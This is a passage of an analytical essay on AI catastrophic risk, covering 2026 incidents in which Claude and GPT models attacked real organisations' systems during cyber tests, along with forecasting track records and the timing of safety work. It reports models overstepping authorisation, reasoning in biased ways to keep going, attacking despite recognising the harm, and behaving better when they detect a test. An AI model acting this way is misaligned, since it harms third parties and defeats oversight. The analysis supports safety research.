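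AI can already speed up some alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without human help to train models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as violating people's privacy. It found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. But researchers can write benchmarks only for failures they have thought of, and Anthropic's tests did not cover the most serious failures it disclosed that summer.

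If AI will eventually cross the threshold regardless of speed, faster or slower progress affects the total risk only by changing the chance of catastrophe after AI crosses it. If that chance stays the same, crossing earlier brings the same risk sooner.

### What a catastrophe needs besides capability

A capable system also needs a harmful aim. A person might supply one by misusing it, or the system might be misaligned. It then needs an opportunity, such as access to computers, money or weapons, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Finally, the safeguards have to fail, including every later attempt to regain control, because a disaster that people can recover from isn't existential. The conditional risk is therefore roughly

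**P(harmful aim) × P(opportunity, given the aim) × P(safeguards fail, given both)**

If the probabilities of the aim, the opportunity and the safeguards failing are 50%, 80% and 25%, the conditional risk is 10%. Someone who agreed with the first two figures but gave the safeguards a 75% chance of failing would get 30%. Capability affects these factors too. A system that can break into computers can create some of its own opportunities, and one that plans well is harder to guard against.

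Safeguards can also fail simply because nobody switches them on where they are needed. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were not running on those chats for 11 months, until April 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the question about misalignment in a similar way. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If such misalignment did exist, the report rates it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

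So the argument depends heavily on the models having limited abilities and no hidden misalignment. Fast progress weakens the first assumption, because a model that improves at most things will probably get better at acting covertly too. Anthropic would then have to rely more on knowing its models' aims, which growth curves don't measure. The report also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger.

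### Models that attacked real systems

At the end of July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The company found a fourth in August. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The safeguards that normally stop Claude from helping with attacks were off, as is standard in such tests.

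Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its diagnosis after a fuller investigation, in which researchers reran the models from different points in the records and altered the evidence each time. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

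Results for the other models were more mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often in reruns that included hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it worked out that the systems were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

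The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately given the models internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributed nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. Its rate was therefore about one run in five, compared with one in 79 for the other models combined. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that it had caused no real-world harm.

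Knowing that an action is harmful may not stop a model from taking it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results.

The incidents are good evidence that models can get opportunities nobody meant to give them, but weaker evidence about harmful aims. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to escape oversight. But the runs lasted only about 10 to 34 hours, and long-term power over people would have been little help with any of the tasks. A far more capable model with the same recklessness and a much bigger task might treat human control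 as another obstacle, and these cases are not enough to tell whether it would.

### Are newer models better behaved?

Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might behave better in a real system, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

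It also isn't clear why the rate fell. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they more often recognise a test. If recognising tests explains most of the fall, the lower rate is weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, since it found that more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test it had held back.

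OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra was also better at attacking. It was one of the two models that later broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest practice network. Newer models are not automatically safer or more dangerous.

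### Why METR still judged the risk low

Despite these incidents, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. A model can be reckless without being able to cause a catastrophe. The models could also have crossed Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress while the risk was still low, since that threshold is meant to give early warning. METR reviewed only the part of the August report about automating research and development.

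Outsiders have checked the report's section on misalignment less thoroughly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

A low rating can also go out of date quickly. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would have grown about 2.5-fold between mid-July and early December. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which found that by early spring agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

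The lack of a disaster so far is some evidence of safety, but that evidence depends on people noticing when something goes wrong. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August.

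### Will there be several chances to stop it?

A catastrophe may be unlikely even with capable, misaligned systems if people get many chances to intervene. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation were all automated. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time, partly because robotics improves much more slowly than software, and they think people could reconsider at each major step. Governments could also refuse to give AI control of weapons.

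This is a strong argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against permanent loss of control, because an AI that needed human workers could take power and keep them working. Accumulative risk, in which ordinary harms gradually weaken society, may have no clear checkpoints.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* casts doubt on any checkpoint that comes after someone has built a superintelligence. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might get resources without anyone's permission and prepare for attempts to switch it off. It would be better to intervene before anyone builds one, but that works only if people recognise what they are about to build and agree not to build it. In 2023 no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for.

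Both conditions look hard to meet, given what happened in 2026. The UK institute's security team contained its incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data leaving its systems. But Anthropic took roughly seven months to discover the January break-in, and METR's view that July's models might have crossed the warning threshold appeared 16 weeks after the date it referred to. Outsiders may also never get to use the models that matter most. The Next Web reports that Model 2 in Anthropic's August report is an internal system the company doesn't plan to release.

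Faster progress can leave fewer chances to intervene. Suppose warning signs appear three years before AI becomes dangerous, companies review the evidence every six months, and each review has an independent 50% chance of catching the problem. The chance that all six reviews miss it is about 1.6%. If progress is twice as fast, there is time for only three reviews, and the chance that they all miss it is 12.5%, eight times as high.

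But this assumes that reviews fail independently, and real reviews can share a blind spot. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Repeating its old tests would probably have missed the same problem every time. If all the reviews miss the same problem, six are no better than three. This weakens both the hope that repeated reviews give companies several chances to catch a problem and the claim that speed takes those chances away. Companies would need new kinds of tests more than time to repeat the old ones, though inventing new tests also takes time.

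A company could also hold a review each time its models reached a certain level of capability, rather than on fixed dates, and refuse to go further until the review was finished. Faster progress would then leave less time between reviews but wouldn't reduce their number. The company would have to stop when a review went badly, even if its competitors didn't. Mowshowitz expects the current path to go very badly, but he still thinks governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop.

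### Is safety improving as fast as capability?

Anthropic wrote after its investigation that alignment and security must "mature faster than capabilities advance". Nobody has a measure that shows whether this is happening. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation is an improvement, but it comes from one scenario at one company and doesn't show how much improvement would be enough.

You can roughly estimate total damage by multiplying the number of tasks, the share that go badly wrong and the damage each failure does. Suppose companies use agents for four times as many tasks as a year ago, and a failure can do twice as much damage. The failure rate then has to fall to an eighth of its old level to keep total damage the same. If it started at 80%, it would have to fall to 10%, so a drop to 30% would not be enough. Failure rates in ordinary use are surely far lower than in a scenario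 built to provoke failure, but the same reasoning applies.

Even the rate is difficult to work out. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models at work and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents it knew about. Those four involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million. In the UK institute's test, the rate was one in 12. The rates differ largely because few of Anthropic's records involved a model with both an internet connection and a reason to attack something. A useful measure of safety therefore has to count how often a model had a chance to do harm and didn't take it.

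Testing would also have to detect rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to be realistic enough that the model didn't behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

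The tests would need to stay the same from one model to the next and cover several companies, as Epoch AI's index does for capabilities. They would also need to stay secret. Anthropic now sensibly checks its models for the behaviour in these incidents before release, but later models may do better on those checks without becoming safer in other ways.

An independent group could measure the safeguards more directly by having some models trained with hidden faults and asking auditors to find the faults. If the auditors found 90% of them in one generation of models and 70% in the next, the audits would not be keeping up with capability, even if the models' average behaviour had improved.

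## How trend-based forecasts have fared

People have been forecasting AI's capabilities for years, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Nobody has a similar record of forecasting AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. This happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of it happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

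Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50, so general caution about technology alone doesn't explain their errors on AI.

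Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple rule that extends the current trend or one that assumes nothing will change. Combining everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but even the combined forecasts didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This is only modest evidence for extending AI trends, because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which simple rules work well.

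### Which trend to extend

In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

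METR's November update put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, her January forecast was too low, but her later correction may be too high.

Extending a trend could have given nearly any of these answers. A year of growth from five hours gives about 16 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 50 if it doubles every 3.6 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he faced the same difficulty in early 2025. He couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two trends. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

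Forecasts that look further ahead usually combine several trends, and one bad estimate can spoil the result. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's review of an older model by Cotra, which used the growth of computing power to predict when AI would arrive. The model's estimates of company spending and the falling cost of computing were close. But Cotra assumed, based mainly on a single paper, that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, and 200% to a 243-fold gain.

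### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about how AI would develop year by year. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and finds 19 fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Predictions for later years were less accurate, with seven out of nine right for 2022 but only seven out of 16 for 2024. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, the result is impressive for a story its author never offered as a list of firm predictions.

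Kokotajlo's technical predictions did better than his social ones. He wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer, in organised groups, before answering. That was close to what happened. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate ideological camps. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, though he wasn't sure how large the effect had been. He had also been too optimistic about how quickly companies would build chip factories.

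When asked how much this record should make people trust *AI 2027*, he said "not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier scenario but more technological change, including an intelligence explosion, and nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions.

### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have published their forecasts often enough for others to track them. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 50% chance of arriving. They now use AGI to mean roughly top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

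| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When *AI 2027* came out, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when a forecast allows for long delays. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with the group's new medians, which exaggerated how far the forecasts had slipped.

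AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), however, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and moved their dates slightly earlier again. In November, the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved by much more, to 2027.

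Even under the most aggressive version of the August model, the speed-up behind that move had less than a 4% chance. If Lifland and colleagues read METR's report correctly, the forecast was badly wrong, but METR's range was wide, so this failure is less certain than that of the Olympiad forecast. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. Because the model needed such a large correction after three months, it could need another in either direction.

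### Forecasts that were too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted without relying on a measured trend that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Hans Moravec did extend a measured trend, in computing power, but supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's computing power well before 2010 without becoming intelligent.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's older claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in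 general.

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that something they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. This fits Amodei's claim about code better than Musk's claim about intelligence. Another test will come soon, because Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a chance of about 6%.

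### What large surveys of experts expect

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported one of the early surveys. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

In later surveys, forecasts changed a lot within about a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares two large surveys of AI researchers, from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of all jobs moved from 2164 to 2116. Even slow adoption does not easily explain the 69-year gap between the two milestones in the 2023 survey. Rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the first date moved between the surveys.

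*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the most recent large survey with a full set of dates, conducted in April and May 2026. A standing panel considered AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. This implies a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) for the experts, so their even-odds date is somewhat later.

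That is no earlier than the answer Müller and Bostrom got more than a decade before. The two surveys asked different people about different milestones, so they don't prove that expert opinion hasn't changed, but they are a reason to be careful with the common claim that experts keep predicting earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* does find that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, though it considers none of the groups especially reliable.

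Experts have also underestimated progress on shorter-term questions. The same panel expected the best 80% time horizon to be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured one of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Experts missed by far more in mathematics. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026. This is a good reason to put less weight on the experts' forecast of 2050 for AI that can do nearly every office job, but most office work is much harder to check than a proof.

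### The forecasts people remember

People who collect old forecasts tend to find the striking ones. If 200 people write detailed scenarios and each has a 1% chance of looking prescient by luck, about two will, and people will quote those two. Kokotajlo's record is probably more than luck, since he got many separate things right. But a forecasting tournament is better evidence, because the organisers record everyone's forecasts in advance and score the failures too.

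Scoring forecasts before their deadline also biases the results towards finding that they were too slow. AI can reach a milestone forecast for the end of the year as early as March, but nobody can show that the forecast was too fast until the year is over. Todd scored his forecasts in October. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored ten of hers in August and judged that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but nowhere near organising a 100-guest wedding by itself, a task she had given only a 20% chance for the year. Cotra adds that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

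Tadepalli suspects that people are biased in how they change their minds. He calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and thinks people moved too quickly after METR's report on Anthropic. One test for this bias is to look for a pattern in a forecaster's revisions. Someone who expects to forecast an earlier date next month should adopt it now, so good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next.

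The AI Futures Project does fairly well on this test, since its forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Lifland's older forecasts do worse. His median moved from 2060 to 2031 in about four years, and almost every revision made it earlier. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to go into AI safety. His suspicion was reasonable, but correcting for it seems to have made his forecasts too slow to change.

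Tadepalli's charge may still be true of other people. To find out, someone would have to compare how much they changed their views after METR's report with how much they did so after equally strong evidence on the other side, such as OpenAI's survey of its own researchers.

### From benchmarks to social effects

Forecasters do worse once they leave benchmarks behind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered questions about the year ahead. Some of the results were:

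| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on cybersecurity contest tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

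The median forecast was accurate or fairly accurate on four of the survey's five benchmarks, with Cybench the exception. But the median forecast for revenue was about half the actual figure, and the one for public concern was three times too high. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these two questions.

Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted the year's benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. So a good record of predicting benchmark results doesn't show who is right about when human-level AI will arrive, let alone about what it would do.

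The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise, and it did. This is the closest the survey came to forecasting danger, but the rating describes what a model could help someone do, and it can rise without an attack.

### Forecasts of harm

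Some forecasts are about harm itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These experts think that speed matters, but the fivefold difference is their opinion and has not been tested.

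A few of the panel's other forecasts will soon be testable. The median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. A run of good forecasts like these would show that the panel understands online fraud, which happens every day, but would be much weaker evidence that it understands human extinction.

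In the 2022 tournament, people who did better on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

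Waiting to see whether humanity survives would do little to show which forecast of extinction is right. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction over the next ten years at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The probability of surviving the decade is 90% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, which is only 1.11 times as high. If humanity does survive, someone who began with even odds between the two views should end up giving the second about 53%.

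## How the timing of a risk changes the case for acting on it

Forecasts of AI milestones have often been too early or too late, but the original case for worrying about existential risk didn't depend on them. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away, and Etzioni concluded that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity.

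The computer scientist Stuart Russell had given that answer, although he was already warning about the risk. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

So showing that superintelligence is 30 years away wouldn't refute Russell's argument, but it would weaken some newer ones. Häggström wants to brake at once partly because he sees signs that an intelligence explosion may be close. Anyone who learned that it was 30 years off would have much less reason to stop AI development this month.

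### An asteroid or an overcrowded Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, took the opposite view in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be badly overcrowded in a few hundred years, but working on that now wouldn't be productive. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to other people setting up committees to study killer robots, but he didn't want to sit on one.

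Ng was making two claims, that dangerous AI is very far away and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argued that distance alone is no reason to wait. If astronomers found a large asteroid that was going to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest starting work in 2068. People would start immediately, because they couldn't know in advance how long a solution would take. The date that matters is

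**latest safe start = arrival date − time needed to prepare**

Russell also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, since nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He compares AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

The asteroid isn't a perfect comparison either, because astronomers would know that it would hit and when, but the subtraction still works with rough guesses. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2040 and thinks the safety work will take 15 years should have started in 2025. Someone who expects it in 2028 but thinks the work will take one year can wait until 2027, so the person with the longer timeline has to start first.

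Ng's dates now look too late. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, whereas even Erdil, one of the more careful sceptics, gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Ng's doubt about whether early work is useful has held up better.

### Waiting for an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that we shouldn't wait for a clear sign that AI is near before preparing, because no sign will be clear enough.

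Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving.

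Yudkowsky argues that the warning signs from AI will always be ambiguous. Whenever a system does something impressive, someone can reply that the task was easier than it looked, as many did after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. These examples show that experts can be badly surprised, but not how often, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

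Recent events partly support Yudkowsky. Anthropic set its threshold for accelerated progress in advance, which makes the threshold about as close to a fire alarm as anyone has built. The company announced in November that it had met the threshold, and people are still arguing about what caused the acceleration and whether it will last. But Yudkowsky also thought that people would be embarrassed to call such AI imminent until very near the end, and many now openly call it imminent. Either he was wrong about that or the end is very near, and his argument can't show which.

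### When early work is wasted

Yudkowsky's argument shows that waiting for everyone to agree is a bad plan, but it doesn't show that work done before then is useful. Ng said dangerous AI was so far off that he didn't know "how to productively work on that". He had a point, because researchers who study the wrong kind of system may learn nothing about the kind that matters. A safety researcher in 2015 couldn't have tested ideas on anything like today's language models, because the transformer design behind them dates from 2017.

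Yudkowsky replies that people who say nothing useful can be done yet have rarely looked very hard. He suggests spending two hours trying to think of something, and says that anyone who still wants to wait should have a schedule of what to start and when. Without one, they are like humanity in Russell's joke, retold in TIME, about aliens who email to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply.

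The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord developed the objection more carefully in 2014. He pointed out that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, only to find that the main danger lay elsewhere, that a law would have done more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it is done.

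Ord also gave four reasons to start early:

- It is easier to change direction before a large effort has gone the wrong way.
- New skills and better organisations keep paying off for longer.
- Money and supporters can multiply.
- Some research has to happen in a fixed order, just as a builder can't start the tenth floor before the ninth.

Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Efforts to build up the field or improve its direction could be worth ten times as much if they came early. He therefore wanted people to spend the first decade mainly on gathering money, skills, influence and supporters, with an exception for research that would help show whether the risk was real.

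If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, the same reasoning leads to nearly the opposite advice. Money that earns 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, but grows by only 6% in two. A student who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish too late to help with a system that arrives in 2028. Researchers can also see the risk more clearly than they could in 2014, because they can study systems similar to the ones they worry about. But someone who expects dangerous AI in 2040 still has good reason to train students.

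Nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, and planning for the average date would be a mistake. If AI is equally likely to become dangerous in two years or in 30, the average is 16 years. A ten-year research plan would finish well before then, but it would still have a 50% chance of being too late. It makes more sense to divide the effort between quick measures and slow ones. One reason to favour the quick ones slightly is that many more people will probably be working on the problem if it takes 30 years to arrive.

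### The same total risk at different speeds

Imagine that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a certain period, and that the risk is the same every year. The hazard rate is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it hasn't happened before. It equals

**1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)**

where R is the total risk and n is the number of years. If the period is 10 years, the hazard rate is about 1.05% a year. If it is 50 years, the rate is about 0.21%.

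Delay is five times as harmful when a 10% risk is spread evenly over 10 years as when it is spread over 50. If a safeguard takes five years of work and then removes all the remaining risk, each year people put off starting adds about one percentage point to the total risk in the first case and only 0.2 points in the second.

The safeguard also achieves less when the danger is near. If people start today, it cuts the 10-year risk from 10% to about 5%, because half of that risk falls before the safeguard is ready. It cuts the 50-year risk to about 1%. A nearer risk therefore makes starting more urgent, but also favours measures that work quickly, such as better computer security, over ones that take many years.

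AI risk probably won't stay constant. It might be close to zero until AI crosses some threshold and then rise sharply. In that case, delaying action would add almost no risk until the last date when it could safely begin, but a great deal after that.

The date when capable AI arrives doesn't determine how bad extinction would be or whether the AI would try to take power, although an earlier arrival may leave less time for safety work.

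### Whether later deaths count for less

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate r, something that happens t years from now gets a weight of

**1 / (1 + r)^t**

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm five years away keeps 86% of its weight and one 40 years away keeps 31%. At the same rate, one death today would count for more than 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

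In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad distinguishes two reasons for discounting future benefits. One is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less just because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this view. A child who dies in 2066 loses as much as one who dies in 2031, and it is hard to see why the later date should make the death less bad.

The other reason for discounting is uncertainty, which is much less controversial. A benefit planned for 2066 is worth less today if there may be nobody around to enjoy it. Discounting for that chance doesn't treat anyone's life as less important. The discount can also be small. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out each century, a benefit 40 years away keeps about 91% of its weight, rather than 31%. After 50 centuries, though, it keeps only about one part in 70,000.

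People who count only those now alive have a different reason to care how near a risk is. Extinction in five years would kill nearly everyone now alive. If it came in 40 years, many of them would already have died of other causes, and someone who is 30 today would lose only their old age. If it came in 150 years, it would harm nobody now alive, so on this view it wouldn't matter at all, which many people find hard to accept.

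The date of extinction matters much less to someone who also considers people not yet born. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, extinction in five years instead of 40 would remove only 35 more of those years.

### What surviving this century is worth

Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, showed that in a simple model the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Under that model, someone who counts future people need not put existential risk above everything else. Thorstad develops the model.

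It gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. With a risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries' worth. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through it by f × r. Its value is therefore

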